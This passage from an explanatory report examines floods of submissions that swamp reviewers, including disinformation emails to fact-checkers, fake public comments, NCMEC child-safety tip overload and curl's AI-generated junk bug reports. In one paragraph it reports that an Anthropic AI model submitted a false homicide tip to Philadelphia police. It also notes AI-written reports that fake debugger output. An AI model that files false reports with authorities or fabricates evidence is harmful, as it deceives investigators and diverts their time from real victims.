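One sender's reply suggests a motive other than exhausting reviewers. In February 2024 a journalist at CORRECTIV, a German newsroom, answered one of the emails with an assessment of the stories. The sender thanked CORRECTIV and asked whether "as many people as possible" could see its work. Atanasova and colleagues take this as proof that the senders wanted the false stories in credible outlets, even with a debunking attached. Gilbert likewise calls publication the campaign's ultimate aim. Senders who want an item published aren't indifferent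 to its success, so by that test Operation Overload looks more like a publicity campaign than an attempt to exhaust reviewers.

The two aims are compatible, since an article debunking a fake takes up a journalist's time and also spreads the story. *Operation Overload’s underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), says that the emails were probably meant either to distract fact-checkers from more pressing work or to generate coverage. Meyer calls tying up fact-checkers' capacity a presumed aim. On this evidence, wasting reviewers' time was probably one purpose of the campaign, but nobody has shown that it was the main one.

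### How much damage did it do?

For about 50 of the fakes, Atanasova and colleagues found 250 articles by fact-checkers and news outlets. They thought the total for all the fakes would be at least two to three times higher. If each article took one person a day, which is only a guess, the sample alone took a working year. Some of this work was avoidable, because fact-checkers often debunked stories that others had already debunked, and dozens of articles covered each of a few stories.

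The fact-checkers who received the emails describe them as closer to a nuisance. In *Operation Overload in SEE*, from the Southeast European fact-checking network SEECheck, a Croatian fact-checker says the first few emails passed for real inquiries until suspicious attachments and links revealed that they were not. Darvin Murić, a fact-checker in Montenegro, resented every wasted minute but said the emails had not disrupted the newsroom. Once organisations had warned each other, most learned to recognise the emails and ignore them.

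That recovery depended on the emails being repetitive. A Serbian fact-checker called them "a pretty stereotypical bot job", always in English, full of links and words like "shock". If the organisers had used a language model to write each request differently and in the local language, warnings would have been less useful. Fact-checkers might then have had to distrust every stranger who asked them to check a story, and would have missed some genuine tips.

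ISD also doubts that the campaign reached many ordinary people. In the second quarter of 2025, X removed 73 percent of the posts that ISD sampled, while TikTok and Bluesky removed more than 90 percent. ISD found little sign of real engagement with the rest. These findings are about public reach and don't show how much time fact-checkers lost. No one has published an estimate of which claims fact-checkers would otherwise have investigated, so it's unclear whether the campaign kept them from checking anything important.

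The organisers have continued despite being exposed. Meyer counted 141 videos about German elections between June 30 and August 28, 2026, with false accusations against 53 politicians. Lautman (2026) reports in *Russia Shifts Its Matryoshka Network Toward the U.S. Midterms* that by September the network had also targeted the US midterms, with 16 doctored videos of celebrities. These counts cover videos aimed at voters, so they don't show whether newsrooms are still getting as many emails as in 2025.

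### Fake comments and protest floods

People sent reviewers large floods of invented submissions before generative AI existed. The FCC received one in its 2017 net neutrality proceeding, in which it had also wrongly claimed an attack. In 2021 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake. Broadband companies that wanted the rules repealed had funded a $4.2 million campaign that produced over 8.5 million of the fakes, at about 50 cents each. Contractors were supposed to recruit real supporters, but several made up people's consent instead. A 19-year-old college student who wanted to keep the rules sent another 7.7 million comments under invented names.

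People noticed when they found their own names, or those of dead relatives, on comments they had never written. Analysts also found more than a million comments that repeated the same few sentences with synonyms swapped in. The FCC still repealed the rules that December, saying it had weighed the comments' substance, not their number. Three of the contractors later paid $4.4 million in penalties.

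Both sides were trying to fake public support and had no reason to exhaust the FCC's staff, although an original argument would have been hard to find among 22 million comments. A language model would have removed the clue that the analysts relied on. Max Weiss, a Harvard student, demonstrated this in 2019 by submitting 1,001 machine-written comments, each worded differently, on an Idaho health-care proposal through a federal website. They made up more than half of all the comments. Weiss then told the agency so that it could disregard them.

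Protesters who flood government tip lines are much more open about what they want. In April 2017 US immigration authorities opened a hotline for victims of crimes by immigrants, and callers used it to report space aliens. The agency kept the line open but complained that hoax calls were blocking real victims. In 2023 Missouri's attorney general took down an online form for complaints about transgender health care after people filled it with jokes and film scripts.

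The clearest statement of intent comes from Utah, where in 2024 the state auditor, John Dougall, opened a form for complaints under a new law restricting which public bathrooms transgender people could use. Within a week the form had received more than 10,000 submissions, none of which seemed genuine to Dougall. Supporters of the flood said they hoped to make real complaints too hard to find. The form stayed open, and Dougall's staff had to sort through the submissions.

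In all three protests, reviewers could spot most of the junk at a glance because it was obviously absurd, like a report about a spaceship. The protesters still tied up the phone line in one case and got the form withdrawn in another. Reviewers would take much longer to dismiss plausible AI-written complaints, which protesters could produce as easily as joke ones.

### Police and emergency lines

As of early December 2026, no police force, hotline or emergency service had publicly confirmed an AI-assisted flood meant to exhaust its staff. They do face a growing number of convincing hoaxes. In swatting, a caller invents a bomb threat or a shooting to send armed police to someone's door. Diaz (2026) reports in *AI hoaxes are deceiving 911 dispatchers* that swatters increasingly use synthetic voices and sound effects to fool dispatchers on 911, the US emergency number.

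Swatters usually target the person or school at the address rather than the police, and they make too few calls to overload a dispatch centre. Alan Filion, a Californian teenager and one of the most prolific swatters, made more than 375 hoax calls and threats between August 2022 and January 2024, or about five a week across the country. But one invented shooting can occupy dozens of officers for hours, so a hostile caller could exhaust a small police force with only a few calls.

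The other recent event involved a single item, and no one has shown that a human adversary was behind it. On July 18, 2026, an AI program submitted a fake homicide tip to the Philadelphia police (Wilson, *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder*, 2026). The program was Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and a filter discarded the tip as spam before it reached detectives (Police1, *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case*, 2026). Anthropic informed the police on October 7, almost 12 weeks later (CBS News, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, 2026).

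Floods of calls are an older concern. In October 2016, a teenager's prank made phones in Arizona dial 911 repeatedly, and police in the town of Surprise got more than 100 hang-up calls within minutes. In 2021, the FBI warned that automated calls could keep people from reaching 911. Neither the prank nor the warning involved language models.

The lack of confirmed cases is only modestly reassuring. Hotline staff would almost certainly notice 10,000 film scripts, but they might mistake a few dozen plausible false reports a day for a busy month. Agencies also have little reason to disclose that someone has found a way to slow them down.

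### Is an enemy the main thing to plan for?

Some planners would make a hostile flood their top priority, because an enemy can choose the worst moment and won't stop when the rewards end. CheckFirst noted that its first report did not deter the people behind Operation Overload. Flooding reviewers also costs less now. The broadband campaign paid about 50 cents for each short comment, many of them near-copies, and a language model can now write a long, original one for less.

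The evidence so far suggests that ordinary incentives, rather than deliberate attacks, cause most of the overload. In 2025, Amazon's cautious scanning sent the CyberTipline over six times as many items as Operation Overload emailed to fact-checkers in about nine months. Curl's reviewers were also overloaded without anyone attacking the project.

Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of what the British charity checks. Much of it could come from people seeking clicks or votes in their own country. Reuters Institute's *What fact-checkers in Central and Eastern Europe learnt* (2026) advises newsrooms to be realistic about Russian interference, because domestic actors often produce the most viral and damaging falsehoods.

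Ordinary overload makes deliberate flooding easier. If well-meaning or self-interested senders have already filled a queue to 95 percent of its capacity, a saboteur needs to supply only the last 5 percent. Freeing some capacity protects an institution against both, and for most institutions, reducing the everyday load is the sensible first step. Planning for sabotage makes most sense where one buried item could lead to a death or let a large theft go through. Staff there need to be able to notice a burst of submissions that coincides with another event, and to warn other institutions quickly, as the fact-checkers in Southeast Europe did.

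## What has happened at child-protection hotlines?

Reports of online child abuse arrive faster than US police can investigate them, but AI-generated images make up only a small part of the load. Much more comes from companies that scan their services automatically and prefer to over-report. Most of the AI-related reports in 2025 came from Amazon's scan of its AI training data, and nearly all of Amazon's reports were false alarms, but journalists and politicians took the year's total as proof of a wave of AI-made abuse images.

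### From a platform to a detective

US law requires online platforms to tell NCMEC when they become aware of apparent CSAM, child sex trafficking or attempts to entice a child for sex, but it doesn't require them to look for any of it. In *Testimony of Staca Shehan*, Shehan (2026) told a Senate subcommittee on NCMEC's behalf that the law doesn't require timely or detailed reports either. Researchers explained in a Stanford Law School podcast, *Stanford Internet Observatory's CyberTipline Report*, that searching is voluntary because the Fourth Amendment limits searches by the government. A company that scanned its users' files on government orders would be acting as the government's agent, and courts could then throw out the evidence.

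Companies that look for CSAM often use hash matching. Software turns a file into a short code that identifies it, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of files that analysts have already confirmed as CSAM. NCMEC's analysts review a file at least three times before adding its hash to the list they share with companies. By the end of 2025, the list held more than 12.1 million hashes, and 78 companies had chosen to use it.

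NCMEC runs the same kind of check on what it receives. In 2025, companies sent it 29.4 million images, 48 percent of them unique, and 26.3 million videos, 28 percent of them unique. Once an analyst has labelled a file, the software detects later copies, so staff can focus on new material.

NCMEC then sorts the reports into two groups. A "referral" contains enough for police to act on, usually details about the user, the image and a possible location. An "informational" report contains too little, or concerns a viral image that people have already reported many times. NCMEC counted more than 18.8 million referrals and more than 4.5 million informational reports in 2025. The total exceeds the 21.3 million reports it received, perhaps because some went to agencies in more than one place. Police can see both kinds, and an informational report is not necessarily false.

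More than three-quarters of the reports concern users outside the United States. In 2025, NCMEC traced about 1.9 million reports to individual US states. Most such reports go to one of 61 regional Internet Crimes Against Children task forces, which investigate a report themselves, hand it to local police or drop it. If all 1.9 million had gone to the task forces, each would have received an average of about 85 a day.

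An officer who receives a report may not be allowed to open the attached file immediately. If someone at the company has already viewed the file, the officer sees nothing that a private person hadn't already seen. If only software matched it, opening it may count as a new search, which needs a judge's warrant. A federal appeals court ruled this way in *United States v. Wilson* (2021), where Google's software had matched the files but no employee had viewed them. An earlier ruling, *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), treated NCMEC as an arm of the government, so its staff also stopped opening such files unless they were publicly available. Not every court agrees with *Wilson*, but many police forces get a warrant to be safe.

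When a company skips human review, it therefore saves its moderators a moment's work, but a detective then has to apply for a warrant. Even a warrant that is easy to get delays anyone learning how serious the image is, and police may need more warrants or subpoenas to identify the uploader.

### Two tips that look the same

Many investigators had complained about this system for years before AI became a concern. For the Stanford Internet Observatory study *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (2024), Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues interviewed 66 people, including police, prosecutors, defence lawyers, and staff at platforms and NCMEC. Police said they had far too many tips, and the researchers concluded that officers also couldn't tell which tips mattered.

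Suppose an officer has two tips, each about someone who uploaded a single abuse image. One leads to nothing more, while the other leads to a man who is abusing a child and normally hides his activity well but slipped up once. The officer can't tell from the tips which is which, and so may choose the wrong one even with a sensible rule for what to read first.

Companies could have supplied some of the missing information. The CyberTipline form has many fields, most of them optional, and some companies didn't know which ones police needed. Companies also often failed to tick the box for suspected memes, meaning illegal images that people share as jokes or out of outrage. NCMEC and the police could have told companies how to fill in the form, but they worried that too much guidance would turn the companies into government agents.

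Estimates of how many US tips lead to an arrest ranged from 5 to 7.6 percent. One task force officer estimated that 3.8 percent of the 2022 tips in his state led police to rescue a child or contact one who was being blackmailed with sexual images. Many interviewees thought police would find more abusers if they fully investigated every tip. Nobody can calculate what share of the tips pointing to real abuse this triage catches, because police don't learn what was behind the tips they set aside.

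The law also pushes companies to report more. Alex Stamos, one of the researchers, said on the podcast that a platform faces serious penalties for reporting too little and none for reporting too much. Some local police departments had left the task force network, partly because they feared liability if they didn't act on a tip quickly enough, and this reduced capacity in those places while the volume of tips was rising.

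### Amazon's million false alarms

Amazon scanned images and videos it had taken from the public web. In 2024, its Amazon AI Services account sent NCMEC 30,759 reports, or 84 a day. In the first half of 2025, it sent more than 2,000 a day.

The reporting form of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) had a single checkbox marked "Generative AI", which Amazon ticked. In July 2025 *The New York Times* reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, 380,000 of them from Amazon. The article's headline was about AI-generated abuse images flooding the internet. A press release for a Senate bill then cited the article as evidence that such images had "proliferated at an alarming rate".

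Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* revealed the source of the reports in January 2026. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* calculates that at least 78 percent of the AI-related reports from the first half of 2025 involved no AI-generated CSAM. This figure assumes Amazon was correct that none of the material it reported was AI-generated.

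Amazon (2026) reviewed 1,098,047 items it had reported and found that 99.60 percent were false positives. It confirmed 4,376 as CSAM and retracted the other 1,093,671. The reports had initially seemed to include hundreds of thousands of real abuse images, although Amazon admitted that it used "an over-inclusive threshold" that produced many false positives. It sent the results of the human review to Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, after he asked for an explanation.

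### How a scanner gets 250 wrong for each one right

The simplest kind of hash changes completely if someone alters a single pixel, so an offender can defeat it by cropping a picture. To catch altered copies, companies also use perceptual hashes, which stay similar when a picture changes only a little. Someone has to set how similar two hashes must be to count as a match, and a looser setting catches more altered copies but also flags more harmless pictures whose hashes happen to be close. Amazon didn't give its setting or the type of hash in its letter, but exact matching would be very unlikely to produce a million errors.

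The scanner still classified the vast majority of files correctly. Amazon says in its transparency report that it scanned billions of items. If "billions" means at least two billion, the scanner wrongly flagged at most about one harmless file in 1,800, a specificity above 99.9 percent. But abuse images were so rare in the data that there were about 250 false alarms for every real one. The valid rate was 0.4 percent, less than a tenth of the rate among the reports that exhausted curl's security team in 2025.

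Amazon's loose setting made sense for cleaning training data, because an AI company loses almost nothing by discarding a million harmless pictures out of billions, while keeping one abuse image is a serious mistake. The setting caused trouble when Amazon sent the same matches to a hotline without having anyone look at them, because false positives do much more harm there.

NCMEC couldn't have caught the errors itself. The reports contained neither the files nor their hashes, according to an NCMEC email that Pfefferkorn described, and NCMEC learned about the false positives only about a week before the Bloomberg story. In its defence, Amazon said it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that these reports wouldn't be actionable and had used a separate account to keep them away from its other reports, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*.

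That separation probably limited how much time reviewers lost. Staff can quickly set aside a report with nothing in it, especially if they know which account sends such reports. The greater harm was to public understanding, because Congress and the press spent months discussing a surge in synthetic images that the figures didn't show.

### What is left of the 1.5 million

NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, a page of revised statistics, now gives "more than 400,000" AI-related reports for 2025 instead of 1.5 million, and divides them up:

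| How AI came into the report | Reports |
|---|---|
| A user engaged with or altered a CSAM file through an AI tool, with no text prompt in the report | 145,000+ |
| A user tried to generate CSAM from an uploaded file and text prompts | 30,000+ |
| A company said it found CSAM in training data | 12,000+ |
| A user generated or possessed AI-generated CSAM | 7,000+ |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000+ |
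| Too little information to tell | 200,000+ |

About half of the remaining reports contain no useful information about AI's role in the case. Fewer than 2 percent clearly concern someone who had generated or possessed AI-made CSAM. The roughly 175,000 reports in the first two rows are also serious, but they include cases where someone gave an AI tool an abuse image of a real child, and in many of those the tool may have produced nothing.

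The revision also lowers the growth rate. NCMEC counted 67,000 AI-related reports in 2024, so the original total for 2025 implied a 22-fold rise in a year, while the revised one implies a sixfold rise. The sixfold figure is also uncertain, because Amazon may have ticked the same box on all of its 30,759 reports in 2024, which would make up almost half of that year's AI-related total. The review Amazon described to Grassley covered only 2025.

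Pfefferkorn blamed both organisations. Amazon could have explained its reports in a few sentences at the start. But NCMEC designed the form, and by February 2025 it knew that companies ticked the AI box for synthetic images, for text prompts requesting them, and for known images that somebody had uploaded to a chatbot. NCMEC's technical instructions said that the box was for files believed to be AI-generated. Pfefferkorn wanted separate options for these cases.

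NCMEC replied that it was in an early stage of a multi-year rebuild of its reporting system, and that even the best form depends on what companies choose to enter. Even so, a required question about where a company found the file would have separated training data from users' activity in the first week. In June 2026 the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) was still asking NCMEC, by letter, which companies had sent AI-related reports and how many reports contained content that referred to AI.

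### Meta's tips

Unlike Amazon's reports, which were mostly a problem of counting, Meta's reached detectives. Meta sent nearly 11 million reports in 2025, more than half of everything the CyberTipline received. In February 2026, investigators testified at the trial of New Mexico's child-safety lawsuit against Meta that many of the company's tips were "junk". In March, Hughes and Dinzeo (2026) reported in *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial* that other officials called the tips "trash", and that Meta's head of child safety policy, Ravi Sinha, had blamed federal law for the excess.

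Before the REPORT Act of May 2024, companies had to report only CSAM. The act added child sex trafficking and online enticement, where an adult contacts a child for sexual purposes. Platforms sent NCMEC 8,480 trafficking reports in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025. Enticement reports rose by 158 percent between 2024 and 2025, to 1.4 million. Shehan said the rise in trafficking reports gave a more realistic picture of a crime that companies had barely reported before. That may well be right, but the number of reports doesn't measure how many more victims police found.

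Text is also harder to judge than a known image, which an analyst can match to a list. A conversation may be abusive only if one of the people in it is a child. Meta sent nearly 1.2 million of the enticement and trafficking reports in 2025, and NCMEC told Grassley that police couldn't pursue many of them, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026). Police closed 28 percent of Facebook reports and 36 percent of Instagram reports for lack of information to open an investigation, The Washington Times reported.

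Meta (2026), in its reply to Grassley, attributes the surge partly to the REPORT Act, but it also describes several technical causes, which partly bear out investigators' suspicions about its automated tools:

- A machine classifier guesses users' ages from their profiles and behaviour. When it decides that a self-declared adult is probably a child, Meta may report an ordinary-looking conversation as enticement. Police said that the reports didn't explain the guess well enough for a judge to approve a warrant or subpoena.
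- In mid-2025, wider scanning of Instagram produced many duplicate and near-duplicate reports.
- A fault in how Meta bundled files together sent NCMEC violent images that had nothing to do with children.

Meta says it had used the age classifier for years, so the tool alone can't explain a surge that began in 2024. More plausibly, the new law caused the surge by making far more of the classifier's guesses reportable. The company has since added an explanation of the technology and a label for cases where the software's estimate of a user's age differs from the age the user gave. It also now includes at least 30 messages of conversation in each text-based report.

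According to Meta's letter, Meta and NCMEC created a new category in September 2025 for reports of sexual conversations with a child where there were no aggravating features. NCMEC would treat these reports as informational rather than send them straight to the task forces. In January 2026, Meta discovered that a coding error at NCMEC was sending them to the task forces anyway. Meta says that fixing the error cut the number of non-CSAM reports reaching the task forces by about 45 percent.

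Meta had an interest in blaming someone else's mistake, and the error can't account for complaints from before September 2025. But if the figure is right, a single correction removed nearly half of this part of the load without anyone hiring an officer or discarding a report that both sides considered urgent. Waits at task forces close to full capacity would have fallen by more than 45 percent, because delays grow steeply near that point.

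Sending fewer reports can leave children at risk. NCMEC also faulted Meta for failing on 11 occasions to escalate a child's suicidal thoughts. Meta replied that NCMEC had asked it to limit such reports to the most urgent cases. Both accounts may be accurate. A company that raises its reporting threshold to spare reviewers will send fewer false alarms but miss more children, which is why companies set the threshold low to begin with.

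### What has improved

*Marking Progress in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Pfefferkorn, 2024) reported that Congress and the industry had acted on several of the Stanford recommendations within 100 days, though most of the changes had been underway before the study came out. The REPORT Act let NCMEC use commercial cloud storage; previously, it had to buy and run its own machines. The act also required companies to keep reported material for a year instead of 90 days, so evidence is less likely to be deleted during a slow investigation. An industry group made a guide to writing useful reports freely available. Congress had not yet approved a bigger budget for NCMEC's engineers.

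Another part of the act took effect more slowly. Police also ask NCMEC to help identify children in files seized from offenders. Until January 2026, they had to copy the files to a drive and mail it. They can now submit them online, and did so more than 820 times in roughly the first month. Shehan expects submissions to rise dramatically. That should help identify more victims, and will also give NCMEC's analysts more files to review.

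The Stanford researchers mainly asked companies for complete and accurate reports. The clearest progress came two years later, under pressure from Grassley. In August 2026, NCMEC told him that all eight companies he had questioned had significantly improved, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026). Grindr, a dating app that had included location information in only 4 percent of its 2025 reports, resubmitted about 7,000 reports and promised to fix another 54,000. X.AI, which makes the chatbot Grok, resubmitted its past reports with more detail about users.

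Amazon now has people confirm each match from the public web before it files a report, and it includes the file and its web address. That should remove most of the false positives and let police take a first look at the file without a warrant. The committee credits its own chairman, but "significantly improved" is not a measurement. The share of tips that lead police to an offender or a child would be a better measure. The Stanford study had also recommended that police work with outside researchers to publish what happens to tips after they arrive. In July 2024, Pfefferkorn listed this among the steps nobody had yet taken.

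### Synthetic images

AI-generated abuse images exist in large numbers, but they did not make up most of the 2025 statistics. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds CSAM online and works to get it removed, identified 8,029 AI-generated items in 2025. It confirmed 312,030 reports of CSAM of all kinds that year. The first figure is about 2.6 percent of the second, but one report can cover a web page with many images, so the AI share of all the images was probably smaller.

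In the United States, NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated between January 2023 and December 2025. Companies sent NCMEC about 167 million files in 2023 and 2025 alone, so the labelled ones make up fewer than one in a thousand. This proportion is only a rough guide, because staff will have mistaken some synthetic images for real ones and many of the other files are copies.

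Synthetic images create work out of proportion to these numbers. Analysts have to decide whether there is a real child to find, and they often search the picture for clues. In September 2025 they traced a boy to a middle school in Oklahoma through a logo on a sports uniform, and local police identified and protected him within hours of the referral. A logo in a generated picture might not belong to any school, and analysts could spend the same effort looking for a child who doesn't exist. If they instead dismiss a real photograph as synthetic, a child may stay with an abuser.

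A hotline can't simply give low priority to every image that looks synthetic, because such an image may be the best available lead to a dangerous person. Some offenders alter photographs of children they know, and others make new images of children whose abuse is already on record. NCMEC says that in 2024 and 2025 investigators identified more than 275 direct victims of AI-generated CSAM. In many of these cases, the offender was someone in the child's life with direct access to them.

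Companies could do more of this sorting before they report. NCMEC added an option for marking files as AI-generated in October 2023, but by the end of 2025 companies had used it on just over 11,000 images and videos, about a fourteenth of the number that NCMEC staff had labelled. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, which draws on 52 interviews, found that mainstream platforms report the CSAM they discover without systematically checking whether AI made it. That leaves the job to NCMEC and the police. Social media companies may not know whether an image is AI-generated, but a company whose own tool made it does. X.AI now includes the user's prompt in its reports where there is one, which can show at once whether AI made the image.

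Amazon ticked the AI box on a million reports that had no AI-generated images in them, while other companies left well over 100,000 AI-generated files unmarked. Anyone who relied on companies' labels would have badly overestimated the number of AI-related reports and badly underestimated the number of AI-generated files.

The longer-term worry is that hash matching cannot identify an image that nobody has seen before. NCMEC first received a million images in one day some time before April 2024, according to an account on Stanford Law School's podcast. Staff recovered in only a couple of weeks because almost all of the images were versions of one meme, which software could group and clear together. Stamos predicted that a million different AI-generated images in a day would leave the CyberTipline unable to operate.

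Nothing close to that has happened so far. NCMEC labelled 158,000 files over three years, an average of about 144 a day, although the pace has probably risen. But a person has to look at each new file at least once, and an offender can generate another very quickly.

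## What has happened to bug bounties and software security teams?

A bug bounty pays outsiders who report security flaws privately, which gives them a reason to tell the software's makers about a flaw instead of selling or using it. More serious flaws usually earn more. Many companies and open-source projects run their bounties through a platform such as HackerOne, which keeps a record of each reporter's past submissions.

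curl opened its bounty in April 2019. By the time it ended, in January 2026, the project had paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, as Stenberg wrote in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). At about $1,150 each, the flaws were cheap. Reading the reports cost far more. Stenberg counted almost 600 of them in a little over six years. If each took six hours of the team's time, roughly the middle of his range, the team spent about 40 hours on reports for every flaw it confirmed.

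### From report to fix

On average, someone on curl's team answers a new report within an hour. Triage is easier if the reporter supplies a reproducer, a short program that triggers the flaw. If the claim holds up, most of the work is still to come. The team has to write a patch and a test, and work out which release first contained the mistake. It assigns the flaw a number in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the public catalogue that feeds the US National Vulnerability Database, and writes an advisory to publish with the fixed release. For lesser flaws, anyone can now follow this work through a set of labels that Stenberg describes in *Scrutinize our assessments*.

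After that, everyone who uses curl has to update. Every CVE number creates work for security teams around the world, so Stenberg tries not to issue one for a flaw that could never hurt anyone.

The curl team handles serious flaws faster. On September 15, 2026, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported one that the company's scanning service had found, and the team confirmed it within hours. In theory, a malicious server could use the flaw to run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file to it, but this required so many conditions that a crash was much more likely. The team rated the flaw high severity, the first in curl to get that rating since October 2023, and moved the next release forward by two weeks. Users got the fix on October 14, 29 days after the report. The same release fixed 21 less serious vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*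 (2026).

Rejecting a report can also take months. In December 2025, the curl team fixed a bug in how the software checked web addresses that begin with a dot. Such addresses can't exist in the internet's normal naming system, so the team decided the bug was too far-fetched to count as a vulnerability. The reporter appealed to MITRE, which settles disputes over CVE numbers. MITRE asked the team for its reasons in February, May and June, and then agreed with the team.

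### A year of junk

The share of curl's security reports that were valid fell from over 15 percent to below 5 percent in 2025, while the volume rose from two reports a week in the first half of the year to three or four later on. In one week that December, twelve reports arrived through HackerOne and the team confirmed none of them, according to Stenberg's newsletter of December 20, 2025.

It was unclear whether AI was to blame for all of this. In July 2025, Stenberg estimated that about 20 percent of that year's reports were clearly AI-generated nonsense. Another 5 percent were genuine, and the remaining three-quarters were neither. He suspected that AI had written many of the bad reports in this last group, but he couldn't tell for certain.

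He tried to discourage them in several ways. First he added a question to the form asking whether the reporter had used AI. Three or four people said yes, and then people stopped admitting it, Brockmeier reported. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. He also shamed people in public, which deterred some, but not enough. Public shaming matters little to someone using a throwaway name, and the question relied on people volunteering an answer that would count against them.

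People do admit to using AI where it doesn't hurt their chances. Wordfence, a company that protects WordPress websites, runs a bug bounty that pays several hundred thousand dollars a year. In late November 2025 it began asking researchers whether AI had helped them. The share who said yes rose from 16 percent in the first full week to about 66 percent by spring 2026, according to Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026). Some of the rise may come from people becoming more willing to admit it.

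### curl stops paying

Stenberg had considered ending the rewards since at least mid-2025. He hesitated because skilled professionals might stop examining curl, while people who sincerely thought they were helping would probably keep sending reports anyway. The bounty ended on January 31, 2026. At the same time, the team moved its private reporting form from HackerOne to GitHub, where it keeps curl's code.

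On February 4, 2026, Stenberg posted that ending the bounty might not make much difference. His February 12 newsletter reported fewer submissions, but AI-written junk had already turned up in the new inbox. By February 25 the flow had "dried out substantially", though Stenberg wondered in *curl security moves again* (2026) whether the people behind it hadn't found the new form yet.

GitHub's form was poorly suited to tracking junk reports. The team couldn't publish rejected reports, label them for later counting, or discuss them without the reporter seeing. GitHub also emailed the full text of each report, including details of unfixed flaws. On March 1 the team went back to HackerOne, still without offering any money.

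Reports then came in at about double the 2025 rate, and 15 to 16 percent of them were genuine vulnerabilities, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Many of the rest described real bugs with no security consequences. In one typical week in April, seven reports arrived and the team confirmed one, according to his newsletter of April 11, 2026. Several others that week resulted from unclear documentation.

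Better reports increased the team's workload. Suppose again that a genuine report takes four hours and a worthless one takes half an hour. Twenty reports with one genuine flaw take 13.5 hours, while forty with six genuine flaws take 41. Doubling the number of reports and tripling the share that are genuine therefore roughly triples the work. The real increase was probably larger, because four hours is not long to write a patch, trace the flaw's history and draft an advisory.

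### Did ending the rewards make the difference?

Ending bounty payments may have stopped the junk reports sent to curl. The timing and the motive are consistent with this but don't prove it. Someone who might earn $10,000 has good reason to send a dozen weak claims that they would have little reason to send for free.

Stenberg gives a different explanation. When someone on social media asked what curl had changed to get better reports in March, he replied, as bagder (2026), "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". That is not quite accurate, since curl had changed its rewards once and its platform twice within a month. But the platform changes make it harder to credit the change in rewards, because the drop in February could have come from the missing money, the unfamiliar form, or both. When the old form came back in March, the volume rose to twice its old level with no money on offer,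 which is hard to explain if the money had been drawing the reports in.

Other projects also cast doubt on the simple story that paying bounties causes a flood of reports. Comparable projects that kept paying saw no surge in 2025. At the conference talk that Brockmeier covered, an audience member described a 600 percent increase at a project that had never had a bounty.

In an informal poll by Stenberg, people from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Git and Python, said they were seeing the same improvement in quality as curl. Only people who happened to see his question could answer, so the poll doesn't show how common the trend is, but curl's decision about money can't have changed what people sent to Firefox.

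Better tools would explain both the drop in junk reports and the rise in accurate ones. When an AI model invents a function and fakes a debugger session, the report is junk no matter who sends it, but even a careless person can send an accurate report using a model that can find a real flaw and write a program to trigger it. Ending the rewards probably kept some people from sending more junk, but nobody can say how many, because there is no otherwise identical project that kept its bounty to compare with curl. Better tools look like the larger cause, so ending a bounty is unlikely to bring much relief to a project whose problem is accurate reports.

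### A month with the intake closed

By June 2026 the curl team had been under heavy pressure for about four months, and it decided to stop accepting vulnerability reports for July. Stenberg announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026) that the HackerOne form would close on July 1 and reopen on August 3, and that the team would ignore reports emailed instead. The public tracker for ordinary bugs stayed open, and customers with paid support contracts kept their normal service. Stenberg wrote that everyone else's reports would have to wait until August, even in an emergency.

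The rules of the CVE programme didn't allow for such a holiday. Soon after the announcement, the curl team learned that organisations that issue their own CVE numbers, as curl does, must respond within 72 hours in some urgent cases. The team went ahead anyway, reasoning that someone higher up in the programme could step in, and no such case arose. Three other open-source projects, libexpat, ImageMagick and OctoPrint, also took a break, according to Stenberg's newsletter of June 20, 2026.

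In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg called the month-long closure "possibly our best project decision in a long while". Only one person tried to get around it, by writing to Stenberg's private address, and Stenberg ignored the email. The maintainers reviewed code that had been waiting for months, improved the documentation and took some holiday. No company bought a support contract to keep its access, which Stenberg read as a sign that commercial users weren't worried, though they may not have noticed the closure.

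The curl team expected many saved-up reports in August. The first arrived within 30 minutes of reopening, but only seven came in the first week, including one that described a genuine, low-severity flaw, according to Stenberg's newsletter of August 8, 2026. Before the closure, curl had been getting at least one report a day, so more than 30 would have been waiting if everyone had held on to theirs.

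Some people may have lost interest or also taken July off. A general summer lull seems unlikely, because Stenberg is also on the security teams of other projects that stayed open, and their reports had not really slowed down. Duplicates may be part of the explanation, because when several people find the same flaw with similar tools, a month's delay gives them time to see that someone else has already fixed it.

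Stenberg wrote in his newsletter of September 5, 2026, that the team had an "extensive queue" again, most of it from Aisle, a company that uses AI to search code for flaws. The team had also paused its assessments for a few days to get a release out. The stretch with about ten reports a day came in October.

Closing the intake gave tired people a rest, but it didn't slow the rate at which others found flaws. It also risked leaving a serious report unread, though that didn't happen. If Tong had found the high-severity flaw at the start of July instead of in September, the report would have gone unread for 33 days, longer than the team later took to confirm the flaw, fix it and ship the release. Stenberg said he would be surprised if attackers had gained an edge from the closure, but that nobody knew yet. Unlike a child-protection hotline, a project with one serious flaw in three years can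 reasonably take that chance.

### Minor flaws in public

The team's October decision to handle minor flaws in public was a more lasting change than the one-off closure. Since October 26, 2026, the private form has been reserved for flaws of high or critical severity. Over the previous few years, the team could quickly tell that more than 90 percent of submissions were below high severity, so the new rule made nearly all reports public.

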